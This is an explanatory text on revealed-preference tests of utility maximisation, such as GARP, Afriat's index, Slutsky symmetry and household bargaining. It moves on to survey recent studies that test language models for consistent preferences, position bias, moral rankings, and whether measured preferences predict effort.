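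If the consumer had instead bought 6 apples and 2 loaves on Monday and 2 apples and 6 loaves on Tuesday, each basket would have cost 14 dollars at the other day's prices. These purchases obey GARP, and one utility function that explains them is U, the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, where a is the number of apples and b the number of loaves. On Monday a + 2b can't exceed 10, so U can't either, and the basket bought that day gives U = 10. The same reasoning applies to 2a + b on Tuesday. Afriat's proof constructs a function of this kind from any data that obey GARP, but many other functions would explain the same purchases.

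Since one small mistake violates the axiom, testers also measure how severe the violations are. Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index is the largest fraction by which one can multiply every budget so that no violation remains. In the first example it is 0.8, because a basket that would have cost 8 dollars is no longer strictly cheaper once the budget falls to 8 dollars. One can interpret this as wasting up to 20% of the money through inconsistent choices. A cycle disappears as soon as one of its links does, so the index reflects only the mildest contradiction in the cycle and can be close to 1 even when the others are severe.

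### Why some budgets can't reveal a violation

A consumer can violate GARP only if at least two budgets each allow purchases that the other doesn't. If prices stay the same while income rises, each budget contains all the earlier ones, and any purchases that use up the money will pass, including random ones. Small price changes make the test only slightly more demanding. Suppose the prices are 1 and 1.1 dollars on one day and 1.1 and 1 on the next. If the budget rises from 10 dollars to 12, everything that was affordable on the first day costs at most 11 dollars on the second, so no violation is possible. If the budget stays at 10, violations are possible, but the index can't fall below about 0.91.

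Having few budgets also weakens the test. In the example with apples and bread, a consumer who spends the 10 dollars at random has a one-in-three chance each day of landing on the part of the budget line that allows a contradiction. A contradiction requires this on both days, so random spending passes eight times out of nine. With 50 budgets, 1,225 pairs could conflict, and so could longer cycles. The tester can simulate random purchases on the actual budgets and count how many pass. If most do, the consumer's pass is only weak evidence of a single utility function.

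Dembo and colleagues used data from an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money between three securities, with budgets that varied widely. Each security paid out in one of three possible states of the world. Only 20 people (13%) obeyed GARP perfectly, but at least 68% had an efficiency index above 0.9, so most people were close to maximising some utility function.

Choices can fit some utility function but still violate standard expected utility theory. The participants knew that the second state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was divided between the first and third. Suppose someone faces prices of 1, 2 and 3 and buys 2, 3 and 1 units of the three securities. When the first and third prices are swapped, they swap those two quantities as well. Each time, they buy more of the second security than of either other one, although one of the others is cheaper.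 Under standard expected utility theory, the first purchase makes sense only if the first state has a probability below 1/3, and the second purchase only if the third state does. Both can't be true, because the two probabilities sum to 2/3. But each purchase costs 11 and would have cost 13 at the other prices, so the choices satisfy GARP.

Dembo and colleagues therefore computed similar indices for stricter theories. Only 28.6% of people scored above 0.9 for expected utility with equal probabilities, compared with 68.2% for a broader class of theories that allows people to avoid unknown probabilities. The test for a single utility function is much easier to pass than a test for a particular kind of utility function.

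### Slutsky symmetry

If a researcher has enough data to estimate how demand varies smoothly with prices and income, there is a Jacobian to test after all. Let xᵢ be the amount of good i that a consumer buys, pⱼ the price of good j, and m total spending. The Slutsky matrix, named after the economist Eugen Slutsky, is

Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂m.

The first term is the direct effect of the price on demand. A small price rise makes the consumer poorer by xⱼ dollars per dollar of increase, and the second term adds the effect of giving that money back. S is thus the Jacobian of compensated demand, which is what a consumer buys when given just enough money to offset each price change.

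For a consumer with a utility function, compensated demand is the gradient of a potential, the expenditure function, which gives the least money needed to reach a given utility at given prices. When the price of good i rises by a cent, this cost rises by a cent for each unit bought, so its derivative with respect to pᵢ is xᵢ. S therefore contains the second derivatives of the expenditure function and must be symmetric. Unlike the Jacobian of a velocity, S stays symmetric if we change the unit of a good, because the quantity and the price change by reciprocal factors.

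Utility maximisation also imposes the sign condition that dp·S·dp is never positive for any small price change dp. When S is symmetric, this is equivalent to S having no positive eigenvalues. The condition means that compensated consumers shift their purchases, on balance, away from goods whose prices rise. A matrix can satisfy it without being symmetric, because the antisymmetric part contributes nothing to dp·S·dp. For example, the three-good matrix with rows (−2, 1.5, 0.5), (0.5, −2, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5, −2) satisfies the sign condition, but raising the price of good 2 increases compensated demand for good 1 at a rate of 1.5, while raising the price of good 1 increases compensated demand for good 2 at a rate of only 0.5.

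Moving prices around a loop reveals the problem. The price of good 1 rises by 0.1, then the price of good 2 rises by 0.1, then the first price falls back, and finally the second does, with the consumer compensated for every small change. The prices end where they started, but the consumer has lost (1.5 − 0.5) × 0.1² = 0.01 dollars. This loss is a circulation, and it recurs each time the loop is repeated. A consumer with a utility function would stay at the same utility throughout and finish with the original income. Roughly, the sign condition rules out contradictions between two purchases, and symmetry rules out longer cycles.

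With two goods, S is always symmetric if the consumer spends the whole budget and responds only to relative prices, so the symmetry test needs at least three goods. The cycle criterion similarly needs at least three states.

### Households with two decision-makers

A household's purchases may come from one person's utility function or from a compromise between several. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested this on Canadian household spending surveys. They compared single women, single men and couples without children, fitting the same flexible demand formula to each group. They rejected Slutsky symmetry for couples but not for single people.

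They had a prediction for how the couples should fail. Suppose two partners have different utility functions, u₁ and u₂, and bargain efficiently, meaning that neither could gain without the other losing. The couple then acts as if it maximised μu₁ + u₂, where the weight μ represents the first partner's bargaining power. If μ never changed, the couple would have a single utility function and a symmetric Slutsky matrix Σ. But prices and income can affect bargaining power. If aᵢ is the change in purchases of good i as μ rises, and bⱼ is the change in μ after a compensated rise in the price of good j, the observed matrix is

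Sᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ + aᵢbⱼ.

The added matrix has rank one because all of its rows are multiples of b. Any asymmetry must therefore have the form aᵢbⱼ − aⱼbᵢ, like that of the classifiers whose backward pass didn't match their forward pass. Each additional decision-maker would add another weight and another rank-one term.

Testing this prediction requires data on at least five goods, as Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) explain in *The Economics of the Family*. With four goods, every possible asymmetry has the required form, because the constraints on S leave only three free directions and an antisymmetric matrix in three dimensions never has rank above two.

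The couples' data passed this test, so the evidence is consistent with the couples bargaining efficiently. It doesn't prove that they do, because a test with limited data can miss a departure of higher rank. A second test helps by using factors, such as divorce laws, that may affect a couple's bargaining power without changing either partner's tastes or their joint budget. In the model, these factors act only through μ, so they must all shift spending in the same proportions. If one factor raises spending on clothes by 2 dollars for each dollar it takes from restaurant meals, so must every other. Browning and colleagues report that such tests also tended to support the model.

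Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. Kapan (2009) examined Turkish households during a period of high inflation, which made relative prices vary widely. Single people passed the symmetry test, couples failed it, and the couples' asymmetry was again consistent with rank one. Traditional rural families, however, behaved as if they had one decision-maker. Dauphin and colleagues (2009) reached similar conclusions for couples, and both studies found that children over 16 influenced decisions. Vermeulen (2005) obtained similar results from data on how much people work.

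An estimated demand system might also fail the symmetry test because the formula is wrong, the researcher grouped goods badly, or spending depends on housing and durable goods that the analysis leaves out. These problems should affect single people too, so these explanations are less likely given that single people pass the test, though they can't be excluded. The surveys also combine different households, whose tastes may vary in ways the model doesn't capture. Browning and colleagues, two of whom wrote the original study, report that Luo allowed for some of this variation in a 2002 analysis and the symmetry results held.

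Another test uses the source of a household's income. If the household maximises one utility function, its choices should depend on total income, not on which partner receives it. Browning and Chiappori rejected this prediction for couples as well. Many other studies agree, but Browning and colleagues suspect that journals are reluctant to publish papers that find no effect. A link between a wife's earnings and spending on her clothes also need not reflect her bargaining power, since people who like work may like clothes too.

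Changes in government policy avoid much of this difficulty, because households don't choose them. In 1977 the United Kingdom replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly benefited fathers, with a payment to mothers. Lundberg and colleagues (1997) found that spending on women's and children's clothing then rose relative to spending on men's. Hotchkiss (2005) objected that women in childless couples also seemed to spend more on clothes at the time, but Ward-Batts (2008) showed that the timing didn't match and confirmed the effect with data on individual households. In South Africa, Duflo (2003) studied an extension of state pensions to many black households. Payments to grandmothers greatly improved the health of girls in the family, while equal payments to grandfathers had no significant effect.

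## What choice tests have found in language models

Language models, which are neural networks that produce text, are easier to test for a utility function than people or households. A tester can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each in a fresh conversation, so no answer influences the next. Since 2025, some studies have found that more capable models choose more consistently, while others have rejected the idea that a model's choices come from a single ranking.

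### Asking a model to choose

Several later studies adapted the design of *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The model received each prompt ten times, and then they swapped the two options and asked again. They used the share of answers that chose an option as its choice probability. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the pairs likely to be most informative.

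They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own mean utility μ and its own variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The accuracy of this model on comparisons left out of the fit measures how well a single utility scale describes the choices.

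Some testers read the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token instead of sampling repeatedly. This gives exact choice probabilities from one run, but only if the model answers without reasoning first.

### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models. The probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell steeply as scores on a general-knowledge exam rose. It was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for an indifferent agent. The larger models also chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

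These choices had no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 models to choose between two tasks and then do the one they had chosen. One data set had 900 pairs made from 200 questions, mostly from Quora. The other had 720 pairs made from 180 professional tasks in the GDPval benchmark. To save money, they cut off the models' work on the GDPval tasks after 300 tokens, without telling them in advance. On the Quora questions, the probability of a cycle fell as general capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67.

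The rate of cycles depends on how strong an agent's preferences are as well as how consistent they are. Suppose three options have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 in a Bradley–Terry model. The agent chooses the better of two neighbouring options 73% of the time, and the best over the worst 88% of the time. If we draw one answer for each pair, the three answers form a cycle 12.7% of the time. With utilities of 0, 5 and 10, they do so less than 0.01% of the time. Each agent fits a single utility function exactly, but the second has stronger preferences. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models also had stronger preferences, which may explain part of the fall in cycles.

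The choice of options matters for the same reason. If a list runs from a pet parrot to saving a child's life, few triples drawn from it contain three outcomes of nearly equal value. A model could rank such a list almost perfectly and still choose inconsistently between outcomes of similar value.

### Testing for a single ranking

Chawla and colleagues asked whether any single ranking with random errors could explain a model's choices. They gave seven open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks called for judgement about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two had correct answers, and the models had to pick the city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair in four wordings and both orders, with randomly chosen letters as labels.

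Their statistic measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered the items by average win rate and took every triple A, B, C in that order. For each triple, they recorded how far the rate of choosing A over C fell short of the larger of the rates for A over B and B over C, or zero if it didn't. The statistic is the average of these shortfalls, and like entropy production it has a noise floor. To estimate the floor, they fitted a non-decreasing curve relating the gap between two items' average win rates to the choice probability, then simulated 1,000 data sets from it.

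The observed shortfall exceeded what the simulations allowed in nearly every combination of model and task. It also remained significant within each fixed wording and order, so differences between prompts can't explain it. But the excess varied widely. Within fixed prompts, it was typically 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B comparing cities and 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

This result is compatible with low cycle counts. For example, the earlier agent with choice rates of 80%, 80% and 60% has no cycle in its majority choices but fails strong transitivity. Also, a correlation between capability and cycles shows that larger models come closer to a single ranking, but a significance test with many samples can reject even a ranking that is nearly right.

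Rejecting strong transitivity doesn't rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted either. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The utilities of A and B fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that of C with a standard deviation of 3. The formula gives a 92% chance of choosing A over B, 63% for B over C and 74% for A over C. Strong transitivity requires at least 92% for A over C, so the agent violates it, although its mean utilities form one ranking. Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that all items are equally noisy.

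A majority cycle rules out both versions, and choice tests have found such cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues explain such patterns as a mixture of several consistent rankings, with the model drawing one for each answer. In most cases, a mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking. But a mixture doesn't explain Gemma 4 31B's excess shortfall of about 3 points within fixed prompts on the car dilemmas, because the fit found only one ranking there. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise between items can look like several rankings.

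The factual tasks show that inconsistent choices need not reflect competing values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet models' choices about them were also inconsistent. Denver was third among the 50 cities in two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B but 41st in the model's main ranking, probably because its knowledge about Denver is confused.

### Seven moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models rank seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. Each question described two violations in one sentence each and asked which was morally worse. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles in both orders, using six sets of violations of decreasing severity. With five models, this gave 60 sets of choices. They read the choice probabilities directly from the models'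 outputs.

They applied three tests to each set:

| Test | Condition | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking agrees with at least half the probability in every pair | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| High certainty | One ranking agrees with at least 90% of the probability in every pair | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| Mixture | Some mixture of rankings reproduces all the probabilities | 13 of 60 (22%) |

The 60% pass rate is far above chance. A model that picked a winner at random in every pair would rank seven principles consistently only 0.24% of the time. The test is also strict, because each set contains 35 triples and a single cycle makes the whole set fail. If just 1% of triples were cyclic, up to 35% of sets could fail.

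Many of the passes reflect only slight preferences. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the weak test in nine of its 12 sets but never passed the high-certainty test. The weak test counts a 51% probability as a preference, the same as 99%, so a nearly indifferent model can appear to have a ranking.

The low pass rate on the mixture test need not contradict Chawla and colleagues. A mixture can predict held-out choices better than one ranking does without reproducing every probability, whereas a single triple outside the permitted range fails Wasson and colleagues' test. For instance, a model that always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only half the time, passes the weak test and fails the mixture test.

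### Position bias

Language models often favour an option because of where it appears or which label it has. The earlier agent that favoured the first option seemed to have cyclic preferences because the tester always showed the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A. Other arrangements give different results, here for a model that always picks the first option:

| Arrangement of the pairs | Apparent result |
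|---|---|
| Random order for each pair, asked once | Cycles in about 25% of triples |
| Items in a fixed list, with the earlier one always first | A perfect ranking that matches the list |
| Both orders equally often | Indifference between all options |

Position bias can create cycles or hide a complete lack of preferences. In Wasson and colleagues' data, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok 4.1 ranked physical harm as the worst violation and emotional harm as the second least bad, and the two swapped places when the order was reversed. A position bias combined with a fixed list would produce this kind of reversal.

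Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options and estimated position bias by adding a constant to the Bradley–Terry model. On the professional tasks, the bias multiplied Llama 3.3 70B's odds of choosing the first option by 257, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option by a factor of about 40. Models that reason before answering were less affected, with their odds on these tasks typically shifting by a factor of 1.8, compared with 11 for the other models.

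This bias accounts for part of the trend in cycles. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose bias alone would make them pick one position at least 76% of the time. On the Quora questions, 14 models remained, and the correlation between capability and cycles weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. On the professional tasks, 13 remained, and the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

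They nevertheless prefer the unfiltered results, arguing that intransitive choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable if the concern is that someone could exploit the model's choices. The unfiltered results are less convincing as evidence about the model's objective, because a model with fixed utilities and a fixed bonus for the option listed first would produce cycles when the options were randomly ordered and none after the tester removed the bonus.

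Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured label bias by offering models two identical investment portfolios. Their index is 1 if a model gives both labels equal probability and 0 if it always picks the same one. Seven of the 12 models scored below 0.02, meaning they gave one label at least 99% of the probability.

To correct for this, they showed each pair in both orders. Let d be the log-odds in favour of one portfolio and b the bonus for being shown first. The log-odds of choosing the first option are d + b in one order and −d + b in the other, so half the difference is d. After this correction, every model always ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above its rival. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

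These options should be easy to rank, because two numbers describe each portfolio completely. The models did worse on a different test, in which Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was inferior to both of the others. This shouldn't affect the odds between the original two. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds didn't change, the models' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. For a single comparison, a score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. The order of the models' preferences was fairly stable, but the strength of those preferences depended on which other portfolios were available.

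### Indifference, averaging and wording

Mazeika and colleagues argue that position bias is how a model expresses indifference when the prompt doesn't let it say "neither". When it had no strong preference, GPT-4o tended to answer A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50% rate for each option, and it made the utility model fit much better. Buchanan and Foster's identical portfolios support the argument, since options of equal value did lead to one-label answers.

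However, averaging would also improve the fit if the bias were hiding real preferences. Suppose a model would choose A over B 73% of the time without bias. With a bias as large as Llama 3.3 70B's, it would choose A 99.9% of the time when A comes first and 1% when A comes second. The average is 50.5%, which looks like indifference, and ten samples in each order would usually give a ten–ten tie. Buchanan and Foster's method of averaging the log-odds would recover the 73% if the tester could accurately measure probabilities so close to 0 and 1.

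Averaging over different questions can also mislead. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over the 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture tests. Those four ranked the violations in nearly the same order, with physical harm always the worst. But Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on the averages after failing it on all 12 individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call this structure an artefact of averaging. It may instead be a weak common tendency, hidden in any one set by the larger effects of wording and order. Either way, the averaged ranking is a poor guide to the single answer a user receives.

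Forcing an answer also discards information. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the two labels. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases or say they are choosing at random. Their mixture model therefore includes a probability that the language model chooses at random, and they discard replies that contain no valid choice.

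Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities they obtained from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with different phrasings, labels and punctuation, and in the middle of long programming tasks, and found high correlations. But a correlation across hundreds of outcomes depends mostly on the large differences in utility, so it can remain high even when outcomes with similar utilities swap order.

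In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models complied more often with transitivity and three other axioms of rational choice when they reasoned before answering. Inducing emotions such as fear, through prompts or changes to the network's internal activity, reduced compliance slightly. Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off to read the probabilities, so their pass rates may understate what the same models can do when they reason. But reasoning doesn't guarantee a single ranking, since DeepSeek-R1 14B reasons before it answers and still failed Chawla and colleagues' test.

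### From consistent choices to objectives

If a model passes these tests, a single utility function describes its choices among the options and prompts tested. Wasson and colleagues stress that a model needs such a ranking to weigh moral values, but that having one is not sufficient, since a process with no moral content could also produce one. Passing also doesn't show that training optimised the utility function.

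Buchanan and Foster fitted the choices of 12 language models with the function μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return, and a larger β means greater aversion to risk. All 12 were risk-averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and its choices matched the targets closely. The test can therefore recover a utility that training optimised. But the same function also described the models they had not trained, so choices alone don't show whether anyone intended the preference.

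Wang and colleagues found preferences that seem to conflict with the models' training. Given a short and a long version of the same task, models were more likely to choose the short one if the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models. Because developers train models to do tedious work for users, Wang and colleagues conclude that the preference emerged without being a training objective. They couldn't test where it came from because they had no access to the models from before the final stages of training.

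The evidence is mixed on whether the utilities predict other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. Answering these questions still means choosing between outcomes, but without a list of options.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best. Each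 prompt had two versions, one offering an outcome the model ranked high and the other an outcome it ranked low. Three language models judged the work without knowing which outcome had been offered.

Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage. The models could have done better, because work prompted with a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons against work from the same prompt without it. They also responded to the promised consequences in some cases, since work that would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor.

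This experiment measures effort, and other kinds of behaviour may follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' refusals and donation advice matched their measured preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

Games come closer to the decisions an agent makes on someone's behalf. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to direct questions and uses them to predict final-round outcomes in several games. Predicted and actual outcomes differed most consistently in the model's own payoff. Differences in the partner's payoff and in the effect on the environment varied by game and model. Differences in foresight can't explain these errors, because a final round has no later moves to plan for.
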